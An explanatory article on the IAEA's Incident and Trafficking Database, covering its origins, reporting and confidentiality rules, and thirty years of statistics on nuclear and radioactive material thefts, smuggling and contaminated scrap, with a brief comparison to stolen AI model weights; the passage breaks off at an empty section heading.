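# The IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database, and whether a similar channel could work for stolen AI model weights

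## What is the Incident and Trafficking Database, and why was it set up?

The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) collection of government reports about nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official supervision. A report may describe a theft, an attempted sale, an arrest at a border, a misplaced piece of equipment or an unexplained find in a scrapyard. The IAEA opened the database to governments in 1995, and 145 states take part voluntarily. Individual reports are for official use only, but the IAEA publishes overall totals each year. *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the latest total as 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025.

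The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose statute took effect in 1957. It aims to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Its safeguards inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and its nuclear security programme helps states guard against thieves, smugglers and terrorists. The database started in the safeguards department and is now part of the security programme. The IAEA staff who run it are called the secretariat. A state can join the database without being a member of the IAEA. Each participating state appoints an official, its point of contact, who sends reports to the secretariat and receives those of other states. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) is the handbook for these officials.

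### The materials

Nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium, and only some of it could be used in a weapon. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more high enriched uranium (HEU), and uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent low enriched uranium, which is the usual fuel of power reactors. A bomb needs HEU or plutonium, so the IAEA's *Trafficking in Nuclear and Radioactive Material in 2005* counts cases involving these two materials separately from the rest.

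A radioactive source is a piece of radioactive material, often sealed in a capsule, that people use for its radiation. Examples in the IAEA's *Measures against Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Sources* (1996) include caesium-137 in industrial gauges, americium-241 in fire detectors and cobalt-60 in medical equipment. Such sources have little or no value for a nuclear weapon, but the stronger ones can injure or kill, and a terrorist could scatter their contents with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The database also covers contaminated objects, such as scrap metal or manufactured goods containing radioactive material.

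Normally, a licensed owner is responsible for each of these items, and a national regulator supervises the owner. Material is "out of regulatory control" if that supervision never existed, or if it failed because somebody lost, stole, abandoned or smuggled the item. Specialists call an unsupervised source an "orphan source".

Most such cases are mundane. For example, a work crew mislays a portable gauge, and the owner cannot find it at the next stock check. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released*, which covers 1993 to 2004, most incidents with radioactive sources involved industrial items used for gauging or for radiography (taking X-ray-like images of welds and other parts). Most of the sources were too weak to pose a serious radiological risk in an attack, but if a lost source ends up in a load of scrap and a recycling plant accidentally melts it, the environmental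 and economic damage may be severe.

An arrest in June 2003 is at the other end of the scale. A person tried to take 170 grams of HEU across a border, far too little for a bomb. But in some smuggling cases, sellers allegedly presented the seized material as a sample of a larger stock, so even a small seizure can indicate a security gap at a plant elsewhere. The ITDB covers both the missing gauge and the smuggled HEU, and sorts incidents into three groups by how likely they are to involve trafficking or malicious use.

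### From press cuttings to state reports

The first documented cases of nuclear smuggling date from the 1990s. The Soviet Union had just broken up, and several of its successor states held nuclear material but had not yet built their own systems of law and control. In one of the earliest cases, in May 1992, Russian authorities seized 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It came from the Luch Scientific Production Association, a Russian plant, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

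The IAEA first responded, in the same year, by keeping a file of press reports. According to *Measures against Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Sources* (1995), an IAEA report to its member states, safeguards staff read a daily collection of media articles, along with trade journals and some government publications. They recorded the details of any incident they found and passed them to colleagues. They then spoke to the diplomatic mission or safeguards authority of the country concerned, and followed up in writing. Nobody analysed the entries. As cases multiplied, governments and journalists asked the IAEA what was happening, and it could give them only limited answers.

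After a run of alarming seizures in 1994, the General Conference, the yearly assembly of IAEA member states, asked for proposals that September. In early November, 96 participants from 46 states and three international organisations met in Vienna. The government experts there agreed unanimously that the IAEA should keep an expanded database to give governments a reliable picture of the whole problem, and that the agency should not take on an investigative role. All but a few wanted the database to cover radioactive sources as well as nuclear material, as long as the IAEA clearly distinguished the danger of weapons proliferation from the danger of radiation injuries. They differed on how much detail the database should hold and who should see it.

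The plan was modest. The secretariat estimated that the database would cost $225,000 a year, including one professional and two clerical posts. The United States gave $400,000 for work against nuclear smuggling, which the IAEA meant to spend on the database in particular.

In December 1994 the Board of Governors, the smaller group of states that steers the IAEA between conferences, asked for more consultation. In March 1995 it asked the Director General to go ahead with a package of measures, including a reliable database of trafficking incidents to assist member states and better inform the public. In May, representatives of 16 countries advised the secretariat on what governments might supply and what they would want in return. On 3 August 1995 the IAEA formally announced the programme. It told member states it was ready to accept their reports and would issue periodic summaries, and invited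 them to name points of contact.

The database started with 70 incidents that the secretariat had collected from open sources: 39 from 1993, 25 from 1994 and six from the first half of 1995. Governments added older cases of their own, the earliest from 1992. Because of these earlier incidents, the database's statistics begin in 1993, although it was founded in 1995.

Governments gradually replaced newspapers as the database's main source. By August 1996, 30 countries had named a point of contact, and the secretariat was asking states to correct the entries it had drawn from the press. The IAEA judged that the 168 events then on file were too few to show any trend. By the mid-2000s the main source had changed, and an IAEA fact sheet on the years 1993 to 2004 describes the database's contents as information that states had confirmed.

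### A wider scope and a new home

The database's founders had smuggling in mind, but in November 2000 the points of contact, at their second meeting, recommended that it also cover other unauthorised activities, and the IAEA widened its scope. States could then report accidental losses, inadvertent shipments, contaminated scrap and finds of uncontrolled material, whether or not anything had crossed a border. The database also covers failed attempts and scams in which a swindler offers harmless material as nuclear or radioactive.

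There is a practical reason to record more than proven trafficking. When a radioactive source disappears, its owner often cannot tell at first whether someone stole it or mislaid it, and a database limited to proven trafficking would miss the incident until somebody found out. However, the broad scope made trafficking harder to pick out among a growing number of minor cases. In 2006 the secretariat began to divide incidents into groups, but its first scheme did not clearly show which ones were related to trafficking, and the participants did not agree on a workable definition of the word until 2015. For the purposes of the database, trafficking means deliberately moving or trading such material without authorisation, especially where there may be, or is known to be, a criminal purpose.

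After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IAEA drew up a plan of activities against nuclear terrorism, and the March 2002 version treated the database as an integral part of the plan. In 2003 the agency moved responsibility for the database from the Department of Safeguards to a new Office of Nuclear Security, in the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security. Since then, the people who collect the voluntary reports have worked in a different department from the inspectors who check on states.

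The system was called the Illicit Trafficking Database until 2012, although by then the name no longer described most of its contents. That year the points of contact agreed on "Incident and Trafficking Database", which kept the old initials, and the IAEA adopted an official subtitle that refers to material out of regulatory control.

### Three purposes

The terms of reference, which set the programme's rules, list three purposes for the database. According to the IAEA's guidelines, these have hardly changed since 1995.

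One purpose of the database is to help states exchange authoritative information promptly. When a new incident is reported, the secretariat notifies every point of contact, and they can pass the news to their own police, customs officers or regulators. An official whose country has seized an unknown container can compare its markings, or a photograph, with what other states have reported. Reporting a loss or theft therefore improves the odds of recovering the material, as Nuclear Engineering International has noted.

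Another purpose is to identify common threats, trends and patterns, which the secretariat looks for in the pooled reports it maintains. States can use the results to decide how to respond to a particular event or to shape their policy against trafficking, and the IAEA uses them in its own security work. A single country may have too few cases in a decade to reveal many patterns. The United Kingdom, for example, had eight in about ten years, according to government data in *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (Pashby, 2026).

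The third purpose is to give the media, "when appropriate", a reliable source of basic information about trafficking incidents. It dates from the years of the press file, when journalists asked the IAEA about reported smuggling and got little in reply. It is also the narrowest of the three purposes, because the terms of reference cover only basic facts and allow them to be withheld.

### What the database is not

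For emergencies, the IAEA runs a system separate from the ITDB, called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). Countries use this secure, 24-hour website to exchange urgent notifications and ask for help, whether the cause is an accident, negligence or a deliberate act. The IAEA (2022) described the two systems as complementary in a webinar announcement, and a state may use both for the same event. If thieves took a dangerous radioactive source used in medicine, a government could warn its neighbours through USIE at once and report the theft to the ITDB after establishing the facts.

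The secretariat may ask a point of contact about an incident in the database, but it does not investigate, which is consistent with what the experts wanted in 1994. By contrast, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement is legally required to tell the IAEA when nuclear material disappears, and the agency must verify the material that the agreement covers.

Several treaties impose further duties, and reporting to the ITDB does not release a state from them. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and its companion on assistance, both of 1986, govern warnings and help in emergencies. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires its parties to inform other states that appear to be concerned, as soon as possible, of any theft of nuclear material or credible threat of one. They must also inform international organisations "where appropriate".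 But in 1996, as the IAEA pointed out, no binding international instrument committed states to report the loss or theft of a radioactive source to an international organisation, so the voluntary database filled a gap in treaty law.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has a separate database called Geiger. It collates law enforcement data on incidents involving nuclear or radiological material so that police can analyse them, whereas the ITDB holds official reports that governments submit through their points of contact.

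### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without its developer. The theft of weights is comparable to the theft of nuclear material in two ways. In both cases, a limited number of holders guard something that is expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A theft in one country may also endanger people in another, whose government might learn of it only if somebody chose to report it.

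## Who can see a report, and what protects it?

States report to the ITDB on a standard document, the incident notification form. It has two parts, which largely determine who can read a report. Part 1 gives basic facts such as the date, place and material, and Part 2 gives the narrative and more sensitive details.

### Who receives what

Participating states have the widest access. The secretariat posts each new form for them in a restricted area of NUSEC, the IAEA's password-protected portal for nuclear security. According to the IAEA's guidelines for points of contact, the agency's Department of Safeguards and its Incident and Emergency Centre also receive the full report.

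International organisations receive only Part 1, whatever the incident. To take part, an organisation must tell the IAEA which of its activities are relevant, and the secretariat decides whether to admit it. Nuclear Engineering International lists INTERPOL, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organization among the bodies with limited access.

The secretariat also writes a bulletin every quarter, a longer analysis every two years and a public factsheet every year.

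| Reader | Part 1 | Part 2 | Quarterly bulletins | Biennial analysis | Yearly factsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating states | Yes | Yes, unless restricted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA safeguards department and emergency centre | Yes | Yes, unless restricted | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Participating international organisations | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-participating states, even if they report | No | No | No | No | Yes |
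| The public | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The biennial analysis draws on Part 2, so international organisations do not receive it. The secretariat posts a draft for participating states' points of contact to review before it is final. A state that hosts a major public event may also receive an analysis written for that event. No other state can see it, and the secretariat removes it from the portal once the host has downloaded it.

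The restricted area also has a search tool, the ITDB Dashboard, which leaves out everything from Part 2. Users can filter incidents by 13 criteria, including the reporting country, and export the results to a spreadsheet. International organisations have the same access to the tool as states, so an INTERPOL official can look up the incidents a particular country has reported.

Participating states can read every other state's reports and have no obligation to file their own. A state outside the programme may also file reports, and some have, but it can see only what is available to the public.

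The public sees totals in the factsheet, which appears at the beginning of each year. Some statistics also go into the IAEA's annual report and its Nuclear Security Report. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, a page on its data platform, has a downloadable file with data up to 2024. Secretariat staff sometimes discuss incidents in lectures meant to promote the programme.

The factsheets describe incidents without saying where they happened. For example, the number of incidents of undetermined intent jumped in 2006, and the IAEA (2019) attributed this to a change in reporting practice "by one country", which it did not name. The same factsheet mentions scrapyards that received metal contaminated with enriched uranium, most recently in 2014, but does not give their locations.

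### Restricting Part 2

In 1996, a year after the database opened, the IAEA divided the notification form into two parts so that a state could report an incident and still withhold some of the details. The state marks Part 2 as restricted. Until it lifts the restriction, the secretariat shares only Part 1 with the other participating states and the rest of the IAEA, including the safeguards department, and uses only Part 1 in its analysis. A revised form in 2006 made the restriction clearer.

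Restricting part of a report is useful when a criminal case is open. If police arrest two people with a container of caesium-137 and believe that a third is still at large, the government may want to warn its neighbours without revealing what the police know. It can release the date, the place and the material in Part 1 and restrict the rest. After the trial, it can lift the restriction and update the report. The IAEA's guidelines recommend much the same sequence for incidents under judicial investigation, with a minimum of data first and more later. They give the type of perpetrator, the intent and the progress of the investigation as examples of details that may be too sensitive to share at the start.

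While a report is restricted, other states can learn from Part 1 that a theft took place, but details of how the thieves got in or which route the smugglers took normally belong in Part 2. A restricted report still counts toward the totals but contributes little to the study of methods. The guidelines set no deadline for lifting a restriction and give no figures on how often states impose one.

Restricting Part 2 is one of several ways a government can limit what it shares. The government decides what its national security rules allow it to write on the form. It may send confidential documents to the IAEA through other secure channels, and the agency stores these separately from the incident record and outside the restricted area. Reports should leave out personal information about perpetrators and anyone else involved, whether or not the state restricts Part 2.

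### Rules for handling reports

The database's terms of reference restrict all data distributed by the secretariat to states' official use. A point of contact who passes a report to colleagues must make this restriction clear to them. Only officials who need the data for their work in nuclear security should receive it.

States apply the need-to-know rule differently. Canada, for example, has two distribution lists. The first is for police, intelligence and border officers, who receive reports of incidents that are, or may be, connected with trafficking or malicious use. The second is for a smaller group that receives every report, including routine ones, and looks for lessons in them.

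The guidelines also contain a model, which states may adapt, in which regulators receive reports of all incidents, and police and security services receive those where trafficking is likely or possible. Customs officers, licensed owners of radioactive material, and unlicensed businesses such as metal recyclers receive reports case by case. For example, a company that uses industrial sources might hear about thefts of similar equipment abroad. Sharing reports with businesses goes further than the rule that only officials should receive the data, and the guidelines do not reconcile the two. In practice, the point of contact has to decide how much a company may learn.

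Each state may have at most five people with direct access to the restricted area, including the point of contact and any alternate who stands in for that official. The point of contact grants access to the additional users and should revoke it when one of them changes jobs. With 145 participating states, that allows up to 725 national users. More people may read the reports, because these users can forward them to other officials who need them.

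Users log in with a personal account and a second proof of identity, a numerical code sent by email or generated by an authenticator app. The system also has standard defences, such as firewalls, anti-malware software, vulnerability scans and regular security updates, with extra protection for administrators' accounts. The IAEA based these controls on a 2013 international standard for information security, which was replaced by a new edition in 2022.

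The portal is much easier to control than the system used until 2011, when the secretariat sent incident forms by fax, analysis reports on paper and yearly collections of incidents on CD-ROM. The secretariat stopped distributing forms by fax in 2013 and accepting them by fax in 2017. A state can still submit a paper form if its own rules forbid sending such information electronically.

The IAEA classes everything in the restricted area as "Restricted Information" unless the reporting state asks for something else. The label covers information whose unauthorised disclosure could harm the IAEA's own interests, including by causing "inconvenience and embarrassment". That is a fairly mild definition for a collection that may describe gaps in the security of dangerous material. It also concerns harm to the agency, though the reporting state may have more to lose from a leak. The IAEA keeps truly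 confidential papers elsewhere.

A further rule is that a state should not publish another state's data without that state's prior consent. This leaves each government free to decide what to release about its own incidents.

These arrangements are weakest after a report leaves the portal. The secretariat can close an account but cannot retrieve a spreadsheet that someone has already exported. The IAEA describes security as a shared responsibility. The agency protects the portal, and the points of contact protect their passwords and whatever they extract. The guidelines are advisory and set out no penalty for a government that passes on another government's report. The system therefore depends on the discretion of officials in 145 states. Each state has a reason to be careful, because the others hold its reports too.

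### The limits of the protection

Reports are secret from the public, but every form identifies the state that sent it, and every other participating state can read it. At the end of 2018, the participants included India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States. A government that reports a theft from one of its laboratories has to assume that its rivals will learn of it. Restricting Part 2 would keep the details from them, but they would still see the date, the place and the material.

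Removing country names from the reports would probably make the database less useful. An official who has seized an unlabelled container needs to know which country lost something like it. The secretariat keeps a list of points of contact so that officials can approach each other directly, but they wouldn't know whom to contact if a report didn't name the country.

"Access to the complete database is limited to a small number of IAEA staff", according to the agency's 2026 factsheet, which Pashby quotes. The agency used the same words in 2019. The factsheets do not define the complete database, but it presumably includes the restricted versions of Part 2 that other states cannot open.

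A government deciding what to report might also consider that safeguards inspectors could see it. The Department of Safeguards no longer runs the database, but it still receives the reports. This could matter if a state reports seizing uranium that came from one of its own plants while its official accounts show none missing, because inspectors would then have two documents that do not match. The guidelines contain no rule against comparing a voluntary report with a state's accounts. A government can restrict Part 2, but inspectors would still learn from Part 1 that nuclear material had turned up, and where. This matters less for lost radioactive sources, which account for many of the routine reports, because safeguards cover nuclear material.

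Neither the guidelines nor the factsheets describe any legal protection for whoever reports, such as an assurance that a regulator will not fine a company over a lost source or that a prosecutor will not use the facts in court. An editorial note in the guidelines expressly leaves aside all questions of legal responsibility for acts or omissions.

Such a promise would come late anyway. A haulier that loses a package usually tells the national regulator or the police, who inform the point of contact, who then reports to Vienna. By the time the secretariat opens the form, the authorities that could punish the haulier already know what happened. The database's confidentiality protects governments from publicity, but it doesn't stop them from punishing their own companies or hospitals for losing material.

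### Britain's list

A state can disclose on its own what it has reported to the ITDB. In September 2026 the UK Home Office released a table of the eight incidents that the country had reported, after *20 Working Days*, the newsletter in which Pashby published the story, asked for its submissions since 2015.

One was the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, who was killed with polonium-210 in 2006. The Home Office listed it under 2016, possibly because a public inquiry published its findings that year. Another entry, from 2021, concerned fluorine-18 that was lost and later found, and a news agency appears to have covered it at the time. Pashby could not establish whether all eight had been public before.

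The disclosure complied with the rule on consent, since Britain released only its own data. It also allowed a comparison that had not been possible before. *Missing radioactive capsule in Western Australia and implications for the UK* (2023), a reply by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to a freedom-of-information request, lists thefts and losses of radioactive material in transport. It records two thefts in the financial year 2020/21 and five incidents in 2021/22: three attempted thefts of vehicles that happened to be carrying radioactive packages, and two lost packages that were later found.

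The regulator's figures for two years thus include almost as many incidents as Britain reported to the IAEA in a decade. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the Home Office doesn't count an attempt to steal a van as an attempt to steal the material inside it. But nobody outside the system could have asked about the difference without the Home Office's table.

### Secrecy and public accountability

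The yearly factsheet only partly serves the database's stated purpose of informing the media. Journalists can use it to find out how many thefts states have reported since 1993, but not to check a rumoured theft in a particular city.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of a theft may show other thieves which depots have poor locks or which drivers leave their vans unattended. Publicity can also alert suspects the police have not yet caught. Some countries classify information about such incidents, and the IAEA advises states to appoint points of contact with clearance to handle it.

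Confidentiality may also bring in countries that would not report publicly. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research institute, has tried to build a public equivalent of the ITDB from open sources. CNS's *Nuclear Trafficking 2020* (2020) found that only six countries reported incidents publicly in a regular and transparent way: Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. For the rest, CNS had to rely mostly on news reports.

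In 2018, 49 states reported incidents to the ITDB, whereas CNS found incidents in 23 countries. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because a report that reached the IAEA in 2018 could concern an earlier event. Even so, the confidential database seems to have covered about twice as many countries as CNS researchers found without access to it.

Public incident counts can mislead when only some governments routinely publish incidents. As CNS pointed out, France and Germany make comparable use of radioactive material, but the public count for Germany was far lower because its government did not routinely publish incidents. A reader comparing the two counts might wrongly conclude that France was more careless. If the IAEA published the number of reports from each country, the governments that report conscientiously could look worst.

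One argument for more openness is that the people affected by weak controls need to know about them. The factsheet for 2025, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, noted a persistent problem with the unauthorised disposal of radioactive sources "in some countries". Voters in those countries cannot tell from the factsheet that it refers to them, so it gives them no reason to press their governments for better controls. Other governments can identify those countries from the database, but they may have little interest in raising the matter in public.

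Journalists still report these incidents when official details are secret, but they have to rely on other sources, and CNS found that their stories were often inaccurate. Mistakes included naming the wrong isotope and exaggerating the amount of material, its value or the threat it posed. Publishing basic official facts would help correct them.

Some of those facts are already public in a separate list of nuclear and radiological events that the IAEA (2026) keeps on an open website. Each entry includes the country. In one entry, a courier company took a package containing a selenium-75 source for industrial radiography to the wrong address in Aberdeen on 25 June 2026. The entry includes the company's name, the strength of the source and the event's rating, which was level 2 on the international 0-to-7 scale for such events. About ten weeks after the event, Britain's nuclear regulator supplied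 the information.

Misrouting, meaning delivery to the wrong address, is also one of the ITDB's 14 types of incident. If Britain reported the Aberdeen case to the ITDB too, the public would see it only as part of a total, even though the details are on another IAEA website. It is hard to see what secrecy protects in a case like this. The package is no longer at the wrong address, no criminal could benefit from learning what the police know, and the regulator has already published the company's name.

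A seizure of HEU with suspects still at large is a much stronger case for secrecy, and the form already allows for it by letting a state restrict Part 2. It is less clear whether Part 1 also needs to be secret once an incident is over. Britain's table and the regular publications of six other countries suggest that governments can release this kind of information about many incidents without giving up the confidential exchange. The main objection is that governments care about embarrassment even when security is not at stake, and some might stop reporting if they expected to be named publicly. Letting each state decide when to release its own Part 1 would meet that objection, but it would probably produce more information about the countries that are already open and little about the others.

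## What have thirty years of reports shown?

Most incidents in the database probably did not involve trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA's factsheet of March 2026 covers 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 359 of them (nearly 8 per cent) are in Group I, where trafficking or malicious use is confirmed or likely. Another 1,120 (24 per cent) are in Group II, where the intent is undetermined, and 3,147 (68 per cent) are in Group III, where trafficking or malicious use is absent or unlikely.

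Trafficking has become an even smaller share of reported incidents in recent years. The IAEA's factsheet for 1993 to 2018 uses the same three groups, so the figures can be compared.

| Group | End of 2018 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: trafficking or malicious use confirmed or likely | 285 | 359 | 74 |
| II: intent undetermined | 965 | 1,120 | 155 |
| III: trafficking or malicious use absent or unlikely | 2,247 | 3,147 | 900 |
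| Total | 3,497 | 4,626 | 1,129 |

Group III made up 64 per cent of the incidents on file at the end of 2018, but 80 per cent of the increase since then. New information about an old incident can move it from one group to another, which may explain part of the shift.

The yearly trafficking counts are small, and one quiet year is weak evidence that smuggling is dying out. Power Technology reported six trafficking incidents for 2019. The IAEA announced six likely cases for 2023 (IAEA (2024)) and three for 2024 (IAEA (2025)). Together these three years account for only 15 of the 74 incidents added to Group I since 2018. Either the other four years were much busier, or states reported or reclassified older cases.

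Of all incidents, 14 per cent involved nuclear material, 60 per cent other radioactive material, and 26 per cent contaminated or other material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). That is about 650, 2,800 and 1,200 incidents, respectively.

Nuclear material used to account for a larger share of incidents. At the end of 2004 the database held just over 650 confirmed incidents, and the IAEA said about 30 per cent of them, or roughly 200, involved nuclear material. States have since added nearly 4,000 incidents, of which about 450, or about one in nine, involved nuclear material. The IAEA describes a long-term decline in nuclear incidents and an increase in other incidents. It associates these trends with better detection and changes in reporting, among other things, so they don't directly measure how well states guard their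 material.

### Theft during transport

States have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about one incident in six. Almost 55 per cent of them, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. The IAEA publicises this finding more than any other.

Much of the stolen material is still missing, but some news reports have exaggerated how much. The confusion comes from the IAEA's press release, reproduced in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Database* (2026), which describes the cases without a recovery as "more than 59% of those transport-related cases – about 400 incidents". The 400 is the total number of thefts in transport (55 per cent of 730). The material has not been recovered in about 59 per cent of those thefts, or roughly 237.

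Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reported that over 400 thefts of "nuclear materials" were unresolved. The number of unrecovered transport thefts is about 40 per cent lower, and most of the items states report stolen or lost are radioactive sources, not nuclear material. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) mistakenly reported that stolen radioactive material usually stays missing, although the IAEA's percentage applies only to thefts in transport.

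The 730 cases include attempted thefts, which left nothing to recover. If some of the 400 transport cases were only attempts, the 237 unrecovered cases make up more than 59 per cent of completed thefts during transport.

But an owner may recover a source without the IAEA hearing of it. The agency ranks sealed sources by the harm they could do, from Category 1, where a few minutes near an unshielded source can be fatal, to Category 5, the least dangerous. In its factsheet for 1993 to 2018, the IAEA reported a high recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3, which it credited to the authorities' efforts to find the sources. For most incidents in Categories 4 and 5, it had received no report confirming a recovery. Those sources may still be missing, or the states may not have sent an update. If the same pattern holds for thefts in transport, most of the 237 cases involve Categories 4 and 5.

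A count of unrecovered thefts gives every missing source the same weight, although how long a source stays dangerous depends partly on the isotope. In October 2026 thieves in Greater São Paulo stole a vehicle carrying actinium-225, which doctors use to treat cancer. The vehicle had been found but the material was still missing when Campos (2026) reported the theft in *Material radioativo é roubado na Grande São Paulo e agência alerta população*. Half of any actinium-225 decays in about ten days, so less than two per cent is left after two months. Americium-241, a common isotope in industrial devices, takes more than four centuries to decay by half.

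### Why vehicles are vulnerable

Pletukhina's article *A moving target*, in the IAEA's magazine, describes transport as the stage at which radioactive material is hardest to protect. A storeroom can have thick walls, an alarm and a short list of people with keys, while a van has to stop in traffic, at petrol stations and outside the driver's home.

CNS's public database includes some typical cases from 2019. In one, robbers carjacked staff of a healthcare company who were carrying two Category 3 sources. In another, a civil engineer stopped at his house and left his car running with a Category 4 device inside. A thief took the car and later abandoned it, but kept the device. CNS called this one of the most common types of incident in its database. A third case was an accident, in which an unsecured radiography camera with a Category 2 source fell off an open pickup. Somebody found the camera,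 but CNS noted that in many similar cases the device is not recovered.

Often the thief may not have been looking for radioactive material, as in the attempted vehicle thefts on the British regulator's list. According to Nuclear News, the IAEA believes that other thieves may expect a high price for a device containing it, either for resale or as scrap metal.

The intent behind 86.6 per cent of thefts remains undetermined, according to the factsheet as quoted by Pashby. That is about 630 cases, which would be more than half of Group II. The IAEA has confirmed a connection with trafficking in nearly 4 per cent of thefts, or just under 30. The theft of a gauge from a van may be an ordinary car crime or the start of a smuggling case, and if the police never find the thief, the incident stays in Group II.

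Most reported thefts happen in transport, but the risk to any single shipment is small. The IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place every year. Four hundred reported thefts over 33 years come to about 12 a year, or less than one per million shipments at the current volume. The real rate is probably higher, because reporting is voluntary and earlier years may have had fewer shipments.

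Transport's share of all thefts since 1993 has also been rising, from 52 per cent in the data to 2023 to almost 55 per cent in the data to 2025. That is a noticeable jump for a total built up over three decades. Even if every added theft happened in transport, states must have added at least 30 or so in two years to raise the share that far. The IAEA attributes the high number of reports in 2025 to states reporting older incidents, and a batch of late reports may have moved the share.

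A rising share of thefts during transport could mean that transport has become less secure, or that hospitals and factories have locked up their sources better and thefts from buildings have fallen. Telling the two apart would require yearly counts of thefts from vehicles and from buildings, preferably alongside the number of shipments.

### Smuggling of uranium and plutonium

The IAEA describes most trafficking incidents as opportunistic, with improvised planning, few resources and little technical skill. The motive, where known, was usually money. Over the past decade, however, a few cases appeared better organised and funded, and involved people with a record of trafficking or other crime.

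Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the last in 1994. IAEA inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough to make a nuclear explosive.

In one well-known seizure, on 10 August 1994, German police stopped a passenger who had flown from Moscow to Munich with a powder of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides in his luggage. The powder contained about 360 grams of plutonium. Undercover agents had posed as buyers. A committee of the German parliament later investigated the role of the country's foreign intelligence service, because critics suspected that the agents' offer had brought the plutonium to Germany.

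Four months later, on 14 December, police in Prague found about 2.7 kilograms of uranium, enriched to almost 88 per cent, in a car and arrested three men, one of them a Czech nuclear physicist. The seizure was among the last to involve kilograms, but the amount was only about a tenth of the inspectors' benchmark quantity.

A case in Georgia was more typical in size. In February 2006 police in Tbilisi arrested a Russian man who was trying to sell about 80 grams of HEU to an undercover officer. He said he could supply a few kilograms more, but none was found. Sellers have a reason to invent a larger supply, but police cannot safely assume they are lying.

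The apparent buyers in Munich and Tbilisi worked for the authorities. Attempts to sell therefore show that sellers believe there is a market, but they are much weaker evidence of real buyers. The IAEA cautiously refers to a "perceived demand". It does not know how many sales have succeeded and finds it difficult to characterise an illicit nuclear market at all.

Traffickers may also look like clumsy amateurs partly because clumsy amateurs are easier to catch. A careless seller who offers uranium to strangers is likely to meet an undercover officer eventually, while a careful one with a trusted buyer may never appear in any report. The absence of a kilogram seizure since 1994 is encouraging and would fit with better protection of the stocks that were exposed after the Soviet collapse, but a larger deal may have gone undetected.

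HEU also turns up where there is no sign of trafficking. The IAEA's figures to the end of 2018 divide as follows:

| Material | Trafficking or malicious use | Intent undetermined | No trafficking or malicious use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 12 | 3 | 18 | 33 |
| Plutonium | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Plutonium neutron sources | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

A plutonium neutron source is a sealed capsule used for the neutrons it emits. The IAEA separately counts incidents involving smoke detectors and other items with very little plutonium, and had recorded 60 of these by the end of 2018. A count of "plutonium incidents" could therefore be 4, 20 or 80, depending on what it includes.

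More than half of the 33 incidents with HEU were in Group III. The agency was concerned that HEU repeatedly turned up in metal recycling. These cases may not have involved smugglers, but a properly controlled plant should not let HEU leave as scrap.

### Scrap metal and contaminated goods

Most Group III incidents involve radioactive material that somebody threw away, shipped without permission or found by chance. Many begin with a device whose radioactive source has reached the end of its working life. Disposing of it properly takes money and effort, and the owner may have closed down or forgotten what the device contains. Somebody then discards the device with other old equipment, and it reaches a scrap dealer.

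A scrapyard with a radiation detector may catch a device containing a radioactive source at the gate. If the source is well shielded, or if the yard has no detector, the device may go into a furnace. The heat destroys the source's capsule, and the radioactive material can spread through the metal. Cobalt-60 is a particular problem because it mixes with molten steel and stays in the finished product. A factory may then unknowingly make household goods from radioactive steel. The IAEA warned in its factsheet for 1993 to 2018 that such goods could harm the health of unsuspecting consumers.

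By this stage a single source has turned into many objects, possibly in several countries. A customs officer who finds a contaminated shipment of pipes may be thousands of kilometres from where the owner lost control of the source, so the country that reports the incident may not be the one where the problem began. A shared database helps because the authorities at the destination can describe the goods to the authorities where the metal was melted or the source went missing.

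Reports of this kind increased between 2003 and 2005, when countries were installing more radiation portal monitors (large fixed detectors that scan passing vehicles) at borders and scrapyards. Such incidents presumably happened before, but fewer people had the equipment to notice them. Over the ten years to 2018, Group III reports settled at 100 to 140 a year. The 900 added in the following seven years average just under 130 a year, so the level has hardly changed.

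In 2024 the IAEA saw an increase in incidents with contaminated manufactured goods, such as used pipes. Elena Buglova, who directs the agency's Division of Nuclear Security, concluded that some countries were struggling to prevent the unauthorised disposal of radioactive sources and that the detection equipment was working. Both are plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the count alone how much each contributed, because a country with no detectors would report no contaminated goods, however many it imported.

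### What the analysis has changed

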